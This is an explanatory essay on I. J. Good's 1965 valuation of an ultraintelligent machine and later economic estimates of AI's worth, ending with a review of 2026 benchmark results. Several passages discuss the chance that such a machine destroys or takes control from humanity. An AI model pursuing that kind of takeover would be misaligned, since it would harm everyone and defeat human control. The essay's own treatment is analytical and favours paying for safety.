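Good valued the first ultraintelligent machine at about a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. At that value, spending £100 million on the machine would be a good bet even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. His method shows fairly convincingly that the cost hardly matters, but not whether anyone should build the machine, which depends on how likely it is to do harm.

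### Why not just have children?

Good raised the question of value in response to Bowden's remark that it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. A speaker had recently made a similar point at an engineers' meeting, and Good took this as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

Bowden was really talking about price. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, distinguishes a machine that does a job as well as a person at any price from one that does it at the price of a person. An employer would want only the second. Good's figures suggest that such a machine was a long way off. He thought that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. An American scientist earned about $10,000 a year in the early 1960s, so the same money would have paid 250,000 scientists for forty years.

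Good answered Bowden that double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent machine, but this answer works only if value rises much faster than cost. If a machine that costs twice as much is only twice as useful, Bowden is still right, because two people are cheaper than either machine. The more expensive machine has to do something that no reasonable number of ordinary people could do.

Good may have conceded too much when he agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. A child takes about twenty years to educate, and the next child has to start from the beginning, but engineers could copy what one machine had learned into another. At Good's prices this would not have helped much, since every copy would have needed its own hundred billion dollars' worth of neurons. Today, though, companies spend most of a language model's budget on developing it and can then run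 thousands of copies for comparatively little. If copies are cheap, even a machine of ordinary ability could be worth a lot. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* argues that human-level machine intelligence alone could speed up economic growth enormously.

### From one Keynes to a million

Good needed a figure for the value of a very clever person, and found one in *Problems of economic growth*, a 1963 paper by the British economist Charles Carter in *The Advancement of Science*. According to Good, Carter estimated that Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. This is £100 billion in modern usage, but most British readers in 1963 still took a billion to mean a million million.

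Good does not explain how Carter got the figure. Presumably it depends on Keynes's argument that an economy can get stuck with high unemployment when people and firms spend too little, and that the government should then spend more. Unemployment in Britain averaged more than 10 per cent between the wars. After the Second World War, governments accepted much of Keynes's argument, and unemployment stayed near 2 per cent for about two decades.

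Carter's figure is easy to reach. His £100,000 million was $280 billion at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound. Spread over the 17 years from Keynes's death in 1946 to 1963, that is about $16 billion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output in 1963, which was about $1.7 trillion. So anyone who thinks that Keynes's ideas made the world about 1 per cent richer in each of those years should value him at roughly what Carter did, and at more if the benefit continued after 1963.

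Good then argued that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth "far more" than Keynes. Since it would also give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested that it "might not be extravagant" to value it at a megakeynes. This is a million times Keynes's value of £100,000 million, or £10^17.

British prices have risen between twenty- and thirtyfold since 1963, depending on the index, so one Keynes would now be £2 trillion to £3 trillion. American prices have risen nearly elevenfold, which gives about $3 trillion.

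| | In units of Keynes | 1963 dollars | 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Good thought someone might pay for the machine | 0.001 | $280 million | $3 billion |
| An artificial brain at $10 a neuron | 0.36 | $100 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Keynes | 1 | $280 billion | $3 trillion |
| World output in 1963 | 6 | $1.7 trillion | $18 trillion |
| The ultraintelligent machine | 1,000,000 | $280,000 trillion | $3 million trillion |

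Good's comparison with Keynes only gives a minimum value for the machine. The factor of a million is his judgement of what human survival is worth, not a claim that the machine would be a million times as clever as Keynes. He did not take the factor from Carter or derive it from anything else.

### What would it cost?

Good's estimates of the cost varied widely. In his 1962 essay he gave the cost as a power of ten. The exponent is blurred in the scan that circulates online, but it appears to be 8.7, give or take 1.0, which would mean about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

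Good thought this figure was high and attributed it to the cortex's ten billion neurons. He added that it might be an overestimate, because electronic parts would be much faster than neurons. If one part could do the work of a million neurons by handling them one after another, ten thousand parts would be enough.

By 1965 Good had decided that the machine would probably have to be ultraparallel. He allowed ten dollars for each artificial neuron, which comes to $100 billion. That is 200 times his central guess from 1962, 20 times the top of his range that year, and about four times the cost of the Apollo programme.

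Even $100 billion was probably too low for a complete copy of a brain. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* gives the number of neurons as a hundred billion, each with about ten thousand inputs on average. Ten times as many neurons would raise Good's total to $1 trillion. The connections could cost much more than the neurons. At one cent per connection, the figure in the estimate that Burck repeated in *Fortune*, ten thousand connections would cost $100 per neuron and the whole brain would cost $10 trillion, about six years of world output at the 1963 level. Good knew that the number of connections was uncertain. He wrote that each neuron had thousands of synapses, but reported that a speaker at the engineers' meeting had put the number at 300,000.

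Good did not expect to raise anything like these sums. He thought that no more than about a millikeynes (£100 million, or $280 million) was likely to be available, and that even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine". At ten dollars a neuron, a millikeynes would buy 28 million neurons, or 0.3 per cent of the brain he had in mind, but by his 1962 guess it would pay for more than half of the machine.

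### The break-even chance

Suppose the machine is worth *V*, an attempt to build it costs *C*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average, the attempt brings in *p* × *V*, so it is worth making if that is more than *C*. The break-even probability is therefore *C* / *V*. For a millikeynes spent on a machine worth a megakeynes, this is

£10^8 / £10^17 = 10^-9

or one in a billion. For the full $100 billion, it is about one in three million.

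Good gave his own figure for the chance that would justify spending a millikeynes. A widely used online transcription of the monograph prints it as "108", with a note to check the superscript. A probability cannot be more than one, so he probably wrote 10^-8, or one in a hundred million, which is ten times the break-even chance. He may have wanted a margin for error or made a mistake.

The calculation compares having the machine with never having it. But Good thought that someone would probably build it by 2000 anyway, so a grant in 1965 might only have made it arrive sooner. Suppose people had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying themselves, and the machine would end this danger. Getting the machine a year earlier would be worth a thousandth of a megakeynes, or a thousand Keynes. Spending a millikeynes to get it a year earlier would break even if it had a one-in-a-million chance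 of working. That is a thousand times the chance required in the original calculation, but most people who believed Good's other claims would still have accepted the bet.

### How likely is the machine to do harm?

Good noted that the machine's value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant. He still used the positive figure to work out what chance of success would justify the cost.

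The chance of harm is easy to add. Suppose human survival is worth a megakeynes and the machine matters only because it affects survival. People survive with probability *s* without the machine and 1 − *h* with it, where *h* is the chance that the machine destroys them. The value of the machine is then (1 − *h* − *s*) megakeynes. If people have an even chance of surviving without the machine, the results for a millikeynes are as follows.

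| Chance that the machine destroys people | Value of the machine | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +400,000 Keynes | 1 in 400 million |
| 49% | +10,000 Keynes | 1 in 10 million |
| 51% | −10,000 Keynes | None |
| 90% | −400,000 Keynes | None |

The chance of success needed to break even is tiny until *h* reaches 50 per cent. Above that, the project isn't worth doing at any price, and a better chance of success makes it worse, because success would be expected to do more harm than good. The cost matters only when the risks with and without the machine are almost exactly equal.

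So the decision depends on whether people are safer with the machine or without it. Taken literally, the monograph's opening claim that survival depends on the machine would put *s* close to zero, and then even a machine with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone would be worth building. If Good's later fear of extinction was right, the machine's value is negative, even with every other number in his calculation unchanged.

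Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter written with Anna Salamon, argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value but that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. This implies that *h* depends partly on what people do, so they can spend money to reduce it. In the example above, cutting *h* by one percentage point is worth 10,000 Keynes if someone is going to build the machine. A millikeynes spent on control would therefore break even if it cut the risk by one in a billion. Good's arithmetic supports paying for safety as strongly as paying for the machine, though in 1965 he applied it only to the machine.

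Good also listed moral questions that could affect the total. He asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially if it had chemical neurons, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete. If machines can suffer, their suffering should presumably count in their value to the world, but Good did not try to put a price on it.

### Was Keynes really worth that much?

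The worth of a person's ideas is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. Michał Kalecki published a theory much like Keynes's in Polish in 1933, and Swedish economists were arguing for public spending against unemployment at about the same time. If governments would have adopted the same policies five or ten years later without Keynes, his work was worth only five or ten years of the benefit.

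It is also unclear how much Keynes's policies contributed to full employment. In 1968 the economist Robin Matthews pointed out that since the war, British governments had usually taken in more than they spent on day-to-day items, the opposite of what Keynes recommended for a slump. He thought high investment better explained full employment. Keynes might still deserve some credit if firms invested because they trusted the government to prevent a slump, but this is hard to measure.

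Good wrote of Keynes's value to the world, but Johnson (1976), in *Keynes and the developing world*, argued that Keynes was always primarily concerned with Britain. Keynes's only major work on what economists now call development was about India's currency. Johnson's point suggests that a lot of Keynes's value went to a few rich countries, but other countries got some of it, because he helped design the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which worked in much of the world.

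Good also chose his example after the fact. Plenty of people as clever as Keynes have had no noticeable effect on the world economy, so the expected value of someone of his ability picked at random would be much less than one Keynes. The value of economic advice also depends on whether governments listen. The British Treasury resisted Keynes's proposals for much of the 1930s, and a machine that gave excellent advice could meet the same resistance. Good had considered this problem in 1962, and he expected people to accept the machines' political and economic suggestions provided that they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

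Together, these objections might reduce Carter's figure by a factor of ten or even a hundred. If the machine's value were really a multiple of Keynes's, it would fall by the same factor.

### Can you multiply him by a million?

Keynes was valuable partly because he had an enormous problem to work on. By 1963 British unemployment was low, so a second Keynes with the same interests would have had much less to add, and a millionth almost nothing. The value of intelligence depends on the remaining problems and on whether thinking can solve them.

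Good would probably have replied that the machine would not be limited to economics. In 1962 he expected medicine and other pressing problems to "make giant strides every month" once machines were working on them. But he also expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. He thought they would have to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. Part of their work would therefore be repairing damage they had caused, and that part shouldn't count as a gain.

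The total is also strangely large. A megakeynes is about 170,000 years of world output at the 1963 rate. Nobody could pay that, so it cannot be a price in the ordinary sense. A million gains the size of Keynes's would also not have brought people in 1963 a million times the benefit of one, because extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot.

The figure makes more sense as an estimate of what survival is worth. The world had about 3.2 billion people in 1963, so a megakeynes comes to about $88 million per person. American government departments now value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, or about $1.2 million in 1963 prices. Even if we apply that value to everyone alive in 1963, the total is only about 14,000 Keynes, a seventieth of Good's figure.

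Most of a megakeynes must therefore come from people who were not yet born. If they count as much as people alive today, and "surviving indefinitely" means thousands of generations, Good's figure is much too low. If only living people count, it is about seventy times too high. Choosing between these views is a moral question, and an estimate of Keynes's worth doesn't help answer it.

### Very small chances

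Another difficulty is that the break-even chance of one in a billion is too small to judge. Experts can often tell a project with an even chance from one that will probably fail, but nobody has evidence that could separate a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion. By Good's rule, the first justifies spending a millikeynes and the second does not. A funding committee that followed the rule would have to approve nearly every applicant who mentioned ultraintelligence, since it could hardly be sure that the chance was as low as one in a trillion. An applicant who claimed that the machine was worth ten megakeynes would need a chance of only one in ten billion.

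The same reasoning would justify other projects. If £100 million spent on preventing nuclear war improved the odds of survival by one in a billion, it would be worth the money. So Good's rule does not show that the machine is the best use of that money, which would require comparing how much each project improved the odds.

Some people avoid the difficulty by ignoring very small chances. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in ten thousand as zero. Good would not have liked this, because he thought a probability of zero made it impossible to learn from evidence. According to an excerpt from Barrat's book in Gizmodo, he gave a small positive probability to the existence of God so that new evidence could in principle change his mind. That approach is sensible for learning, but when the stakes are a megakeynes, a chance far too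 small to measure can determine what to do with £100 million.

A small chance of an enormous outcome can count for or against a proposal. Suppose a proposal has one chance in a million of producing a machine that saves everyone and two chances in a million of producing one that kills everyone. Anyone who includes the chance of success has to include the chance of disaster too, and then the proposal is a bad one.

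### An order of magnitude

The best defence of Good is that he only wanted to know whether spending a great deal of money on the machine was reasonable, and an estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still answer that.

Good also did not need to rely on tiny probabilities, since he expected someone to succeed by 2000. Any particular grant would have had a smaller chance, but a project costing the full $100 billion with a one-in-ten chance of success would break even if the machine were worth $1 trillion, or about 3.6 Keynes. Good's estimate could have been more than 250,000 times too high, and he would still have been right to recommend the project. Even if Carter overvalued Keynes a hundredfold and only living people count, the machine is still worth far more than it costs.

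This defence works for the size of the value but not for its sign, because dividing a negative number by a thousand does not make it positive. Anyone using Good's method for a real decision should therefore spend very little time on the value of Keynes and most of it on the chance of harm.

Good also left out the delay before the benefits arrive. Economists normally discount later benefits, which can reduce the value of the distant future by much more than a factor of a thousand, depending on the rate.

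### How much did people spend?

A millikeynes, or $280 million, looked very optimistic in the 1960s. In 1963 Licklider's office at the Defense Department gave MIT about $2.2 million to start Project MAC, which supported Minsky's group as well as work on sharing computers. Good's figure was more than a hundred times as much.

A millikeynes, about $3 billion in today's money, looked very small by 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The 2026 figure is some 240 times a millikeynes. The total for the two years is about $1.1 trillion, close to Good's $100 billion after inflation.

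The comparison is rough. The total includes ordinary computing services and Amazon's warehouses, and it leaves out other companies that spend heavily on AI. It also covers two years of investment by whole companies, while Good's sum was for a single machine.

Good was right that nobody would pay for an ultraintelligent machine because of an argument alone, but funding came before anyone had built one. Companies found that weaker machines were useful enough to sell, and expected better ones to sell for more. Good had predicted that partnerships between people and computers would attract money in much the same way, though he expected this by about 1980.

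The companies did not need his valuation, because they care mainly about the part of the benefit that they can charge for, which is probably a very small share of anything like a megakeynes. They also have little financial reason to count most of the harm. A company can lose no more than it owns, even if its machine costs the world a million Keynes, and most companies own far less than one Keynes.

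## What other ways are there to value a superintelligent machine?

Economists can value a thinking machine without estimating what Keynes was worth. They can add up the wages of the people it replaces, calculate what a larger world economy is worth today, model how fast the economy would grow, or look at what investors pay for the companies trying to build it. The estimates range from about $200 billion a year to a lump sum of $13.5 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). All of them leave out the value of human survival, which made up most of Good's figure.

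### The wages it saves

The simplest method is to ask what people now earn for the work the machine would do. Suppose the machine takes over a share *f* of paid work, total wages are *W*, and it saves a fraction *s* of the wages for that work after its own costs. Its value per year is then

*V* = *f* × *W* × *s*

American employers pay roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of current workplace activities and raise productivity by 16 per cent over a decade or more, according to Letters from Prometheus' *The future of artificial intelligence*. If the machines cost a tenth as much as the workers they replaced, automating a quarter of the work would save 0.25 × $16 trillion × 0.9, or $3.6 trillion a year.

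The economist Daron Acemoglu used much the same method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and got a far smaller answer. He started with the work that AI could affect, about 20 per cent of the total, and kept only the 23 per cent of it that companies would find worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all work. He estimated the saving in labour costs at 27 per cent, so the formula gives about $200 billion a year, or 0.7 per cent of American output. He thought even this was probably too high, because the remaining tasks would be harder to automate than the early ones.

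Neither estimate was meant for a superintelligence, which could do all mental work, but the method cannot produce a much higher figure. It would value a machine that did every American job for free at $16 trillion a year, because the formula counts only work that people already do. It would leave out, for example, the value of a medicine that no human researcher would ever have found.

The method also overvalues work that people would never have paid for at the old price. Nobody would have hired 14,000 clerks to match the speed of the Ferranti computer, so their wages are a poor guide to what it was worth. The pay for a skill can also disappear once machines have it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once. They were in great demand then, but now only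 quiz shows employ such people.

Finally, saving labour on one task does not always lead to more of the finished product. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

### Would people still have work?

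If the workers a machine replaces stay unemployed, the economy produces no more than before, and the saving mostly moves money from workers to the machine's owners. So the method depends on those workers finding other work.

Simon thought people would still have work, even though he expected machines to be able to do anything a person can. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, he argued in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that people and machines could both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity, as long as each did what it was relatively better at.

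Suppose that in an hour a person can cook 10 meals or write one report, and a machine can cook 40 meals or write 40 reports. The machine is better at both. But if the person spends an hour cooking instead of writing a report, the machine saves a quarter of an hour, in which it can write 10 reports. Having the person cook therefore produces nine more reports and the same number of meals.

This shows that the person will have a job, but not that the job will pay enough to live on. An hour of the person's cooking saves a quarter of an hour of the machine's time, so nobody will pay more for it than a quarter of what the machine costs per hour. If the machine costs $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $25 an hour, but if the machine's cost falls to $4, the person can earn at most $1. In the usual textbook example of comparative advantage, trade between countries, the foreign country has a limited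 number of workers, but companies could keep building machines until they were very cheap.

Simon's second argument was about wages. In a competitive economy, the price of a product equals the wages and capital costs of making it. Suppose a product sells for a dollar, with 60 cents going to wages and 40 cents to capital. If an invention halves the labour required, the cost falls to 70 cents. Competition between employers then pushes up wages or the return on capital until the cost is a dollar again. Simon thought the return on capital would hardly change, because people can always save more and build more machines, so wages would have to double. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reports that economists had recently proved a more general version of this result without knowing that it was in Simon's book.

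The argument fails if a machine can make everything, including more machines, without labour, which is the case that Simon expected and Good was trying to value. Suppose that making a dollar's worth of goods this way takes 80 cents of capital at the old return. That cost includes no wages that could rise, so the return on capital has to rise by a quarter. Employers who still use people then pay 50 cents for capital instead of 40. That leaves 50 cents for wages instead of 60, so wages fall by a sixth.

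The historical record supported Simon when he wrote. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed with the economist Robert Heilbroner that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but said they had not pushed them out of the labour market. Past experience may be a poor guide, though, because improving a tool can first create jobs and later eliminate them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with paintbrushes in *Human Compatible* (2019). If the only brushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take thousands of years of work and there would be no house painters. Ordinary brushes make painting cheap enough to employ thousands of people. With spray guns and painting robots, a few people can paint every house that needs it.

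### Ten times the world's output

A second method values what the machine would add to the economy instead of the work it would take over. If it raises output by *ΔY* a year for ever, and people discount the future at a rate *r*, its present value is

*V* = *ΔY* / *r*

The reasoning is the same as for a bank account. At 5 per cent interest, $20 in the bank pays a dollar a year for ever, so a dollar a year for ever is worth $20 today.

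The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Russell (2022). In *If We Succeed*, he estimated that world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year if general-purpose AI gave everyone on earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, a level he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Dividing the annual gain of $674 trillion by 0.05 gives about $13.5 quadrillion. That is roughly 4,500 times Good's figure for the worth of Keynes, in today's money, and less than a two-hundredth of what Good thought the machine was worth.

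Russell expected the gain to come from machines using existing technology more effectively and at greater scale, and did not assume any revolutionary inventions. He thought anyone could then have what amounts to an entire organisation of software and robots to build a bridge or cook dinner for a hundred people. In the earlier book he warned that the numbers are made up unless somebody can explain how AI would raise output per person. His own explanation was that one person could supervise many machines, as when ten people manage a thousand self-driving taxis.

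The result depends heavily on the discount rate. It also depends on how much the economy would grow without the machine, which Russell's calculation ignores by comparing $750 trillion a year with a constant $76 trillion a year. Keynes supposed in 1930 that ordinary progress might make people eight times better off within a century. If world output grew at 3 per cent a year without the machine, it would reach $750 trillion in about 77 years, so the machine would only bring that date forward.

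| Discount rate | Value if the economy would otherwise stand still | Value if it would otherwise grow at 3 per cent to the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $33.7 quadrillion | $20.8 quadrillion |
| 5 per cent | $13.5 quadrillion | $11.7 quadrillion |
| 10 per cent | $6.7 quadrillion | $6.4 quadrillion |

At 5 per cent the correction is small, because most of the value comes from the first few decades, but at 2 per cent it removes more than a third of the value.

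Russell calculated that the value falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Even a twenty-year phase-in would require the world economy to grow by about 12 per cent a year, roughly four times as fast as it does now.

Two other problems are harder to correct for. The method counts a dollar as worth the same to everyone, although most of the gain would go to people who are now poor and would value each dollar more than the average American would. It also counts only the good outcome. Much of Russell's essay explains why such machines might take control from people, but the $13.5 quadrillion leaves out that risk. He gave the figure mainly to explain why companies and governments would be reluctant to stop AI development. In December 2025 he was still using a similar figure, $15 quadrillion, and called it a "magnet", according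 to Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

### Machines that make more machines

In Russell's calculation, output rises to a new level and stays there. I. J. Good expected machines to keep improving, and valuing that improvement requires a model of growth.

Ray Solomonoff built one of the first, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Let *c* be the size of the world's computer science community, counting both people and machines, and start it at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then

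d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

In the first equation, spending money at a rate *R* buys more artificial scientists, and buys them faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the whole computer science community. Those machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 but $100 million after forty years of falling prices, which puts the start of the model in 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, *c* would become infinite after 11 years, in about 2036. It would take 4.6 years at $100 million a year and 21.5 years at $1 million, so a hundredfold increase in spending shortens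 the wait less than fivefold.

Solomonoff thought a hundredfold growth in the scientific community was very likely, though he did not expect growth to be literally infinite. He did not put a price on this, but described it as a year in which people received relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all at once. The dates also assume that somebody has worked out how to program the machines, and he thought the general theory this required could be anywhere from one to fifty years away.

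The weak point is the second equation, in which twice as many scientists always make progress twice as fast. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, tested something close to this. It found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By Solomonoff's equation, they should have made progress 18 times as fast. Solomonoff did see a reason why machines might do better than people. He thought two experts in one head are worth more than two in the same room, because they can share everything they know.

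The economist Robin Hanson made deliberately cautious assumptions in his model. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the machines do. Output grows each year at the rate

*g* = (*a* + *αn* + *γd*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is general technical progress, *n* is population growth and *d* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The Greek letters measure how much labour (*α*), ordinary capital (*β*) and computers (*γ*) matter to production. Hanson set these at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. With technical progress of 1 per cent a year, population growth of 1.5 per cent and computer prices that halve every two years, output grows at 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years.

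If computers can do people's jobs as well, labour's share of 0.25 moves to computers, so *α* becomes zero and *γ* becomes 0.27. Falling computer prices, which had hardly mattered before, now drive economic growth. The economy grows by 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If customers still insist on human service for some things, so that people keep a share of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

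In this model wages fall as fast as computer prices, because nobody pays a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Hanson noted that wages could fall below what people need to live on. People who owned a share of the machines could still grow rich, so the machine's value to each person would depend mostly on what that person owned.

Hanson thought the result was less outlandish than it looked. He cited his own projection from past growth, in which the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, though he said this was very uncertain. The date, at least, was too early. The world economy now grows about 3 per cent a year, and at that rate it takes more than twenty years to double.

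It is also hard to turn his growth rate into a sum of money. The present value of a gain that keeps growing at a rate *g* is *ΔY* / (*r* − *g*), but only if the discount rate *r* is higher than *g*. At 5 per cent interest and 45 per cent growth, the present value would be infinite. Interest rates would rise too, though, since people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save. We therefore cannot use today's discount rate to value a very different economy.

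### Has growth started to speed up?

Recent growth models disagree about as much as the old ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, published a model called GATE in 2025. With its default settings, world output grows by more than 20 per cent a year before machines do half of all tasks, and the best policy would have been to invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. The difference comes mostly from the assumptions. In GATE, machines eventually take over every kind of task, and people invest the extra output in more chips. Acemoglu counts the savings on a fixed list of present-day tasks and leaves out any effect of AI on science.

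Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed to settle such arguments with data. He defined the "singularity" as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. His main point was that fast progress in computing does not guarantee fast growth, because people also spend money on things that improve more slowly. If people spend 2 per cent of their money on computing, which improves by 10 per cent a year, and the rest on things that do not improve, growth is 0.2 per cent a year. Growth rises towards 10 per cent if people spend a larger share on computing as it gets cheaper, and falls towards zero if they spend a smaller share.

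The same applies to production, where companies can also use computers to make more computers. Nordhaus simulated an economy in which firms switch fairly easily from labour to computers. Little seemed to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth became extremely fast. Wages also rose very fast, even though labour's share of income fell towards zero. So he thought Simon was wrong to expect workers to keep a stable share, and also wrong to expect machines able to do everything to leave productivity growth much as it was.

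Nordhaus then looked for the signs of this in American statistics:

| What should happen before the singularity | What he found |
|---|---|
| People spend more of their money on products that are getting cheaper fastest | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes |
| The price of capital goods falls faster and faster | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No |
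| Computers, software and research make up a rising share of capital | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |

He projected the two positive trends forward. In about 2100, give or take twenty years, capital's share of income would reach the level at which growth took off in his simulation. The share of information capital would take more than a century.

These tests are better evidence about the past than about the future. They assume that computers will go on replacing labour about as easily as they have so far, but a machine that could suddenly do most jobs would break that trend without much warning. The data also stop in the early 2010s. Nordhaus found that computers fell from 0.7 per cent of American private capital in 1990 to 0.5 per cent in 2012. The $725 billion that four companies plan to invest in 2026 is probably close to 1 per cent of American private capital, although a good deal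 of it goes on buildings and some of it abroad. The information-capital test would very likely give an earlier date if run again now.

### What investors pay

Investors put a price on AI companies whenever they buy shares in them. In theory a company is worth the present value of its future profits. If next year's profit is *π*, and profits then grow at a rate *g* for ever, its value is

*M* = *π* / (*r* − *g*)

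In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026). If investors want a 10 per cent return and expect long-run growth of 3 per cent, that valuation requires a profit of $98 billion a year. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources for its figure. If that is right, the required profit is well above the company's entire revenue. Its rival Anthropic had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source quoted in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, 2026).

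These prices measure a company's value to its owners, while Good's megakeynes measured a machine's value to the world. In a 2004 paper on the profits from innovation, Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 American innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their inventions. Competitors copied them, prices fell and customers got nearly all the rest. If OpenAI kept the same share, a market value of $1.4 trillion would imply a value to the world of about $64 trillion, less than a two-hundredth of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion. A company that captured 2.2 per cent of Russell's figure would be worth about $300 trillion, more than all the world's listed companies together.

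We cannot tell from this whether investors believe in Russell's outcome, because a share price combines the chance that anyone builds the machine, the chance that this company does it first, and the share of the benefit it could keep. The 2.2 per cent is also an average over ordinary inventions. A company with the only superintelligence in the world might keep far more, or a government might take it away.

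OpenAI's asking price rose by almost two-thirds between March and September, but the value of a superintelligence to humanity presumably did not change that much.

### The estimates side by side

The figures below are not in the same units, so they cannot be ranked from high to low.

| Who | Year | Method | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Multiple of Keynes's value | Worth to humanity, including survival | $280 quadrillion ($3,000 quadrillion in 2026 dollars) |
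| Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* | 1985 | Growth model | Growth of the scientific community, people and machines | At least 100-fold in 11 years |
| Hanson | About 2000 | Growth model | Growth of world output | 45 per cent a year |
| Nordhaus | 2015 | Tests on American data | Date when growth passes 20 per cent a year | About 2100 or later |
| Russell | 2019, repeated in 2022 | Present value of higher output | Extra goods and services, for ever | $13.5 quadrillion |
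| Goldman Sachs, in Letters from Prometheus | 2023 | Labour replaced | Rise in productivity over a decade or more | 16 per cent |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Labour replaced | Rise in productivity over ten years | 0.7 per cent at most |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Growth model | Growth of world output with under half of tasks automated | Over 20 per cent a year |
| OpenAI's investors | 2026 | Market value | Expected profits of one company | $1.4 trillion (asking price) |

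## How close have machines come to Good's definition by 2026?

No machine had met Good's definition by late 2026. The definition requires a machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity. The best systems outdo almost everyone at mathematics problems with checkable answers, but they do worse than people at several kinds of judgement. AI has begun to speed up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at one company, but people still supply most of the important ideas.

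### "All the intellectual activities of any man"

A machine fails Good's standard if anyone alive can do some kind of mental work better than it can, or nearly as well. Machines come closest to that standard in mathematics.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and its top tier is research-level. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 per cent of that tier. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Probably no mathematician working alone could do as well, because the problems come from many specialisms.

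In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi makes the larger claim that Anthropic's Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. If specialists accept the proof, it would be the best evidence yet that machines can help do what no person has done. But because a person contributed to the proof, it would not show that a machine meets Good's definition, which concerns what the machine can do alone.

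ARC-AGI-3 tests a more ordinary ability by putting a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best system scored 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but Good would probably have accepted the higher one because he was interested in whole machines.

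Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would only show that a machine had caught up with people, since people can already solve every environment. FrontierMath can show that a machine has passed most people, but not how far ahead it is once it has solved every problem. Tests can also contain errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42 per cent of its problems.

### How long a task can a machine do?

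METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tried to avoid a fixed ceiling on scores by measuring tasks in human time. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a twelve-hour "time horizon" has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person twelve hours. The model itself does not necessarily work for twelve hours, and a 50% success rate on such tasks would not mark a person as especially clever.

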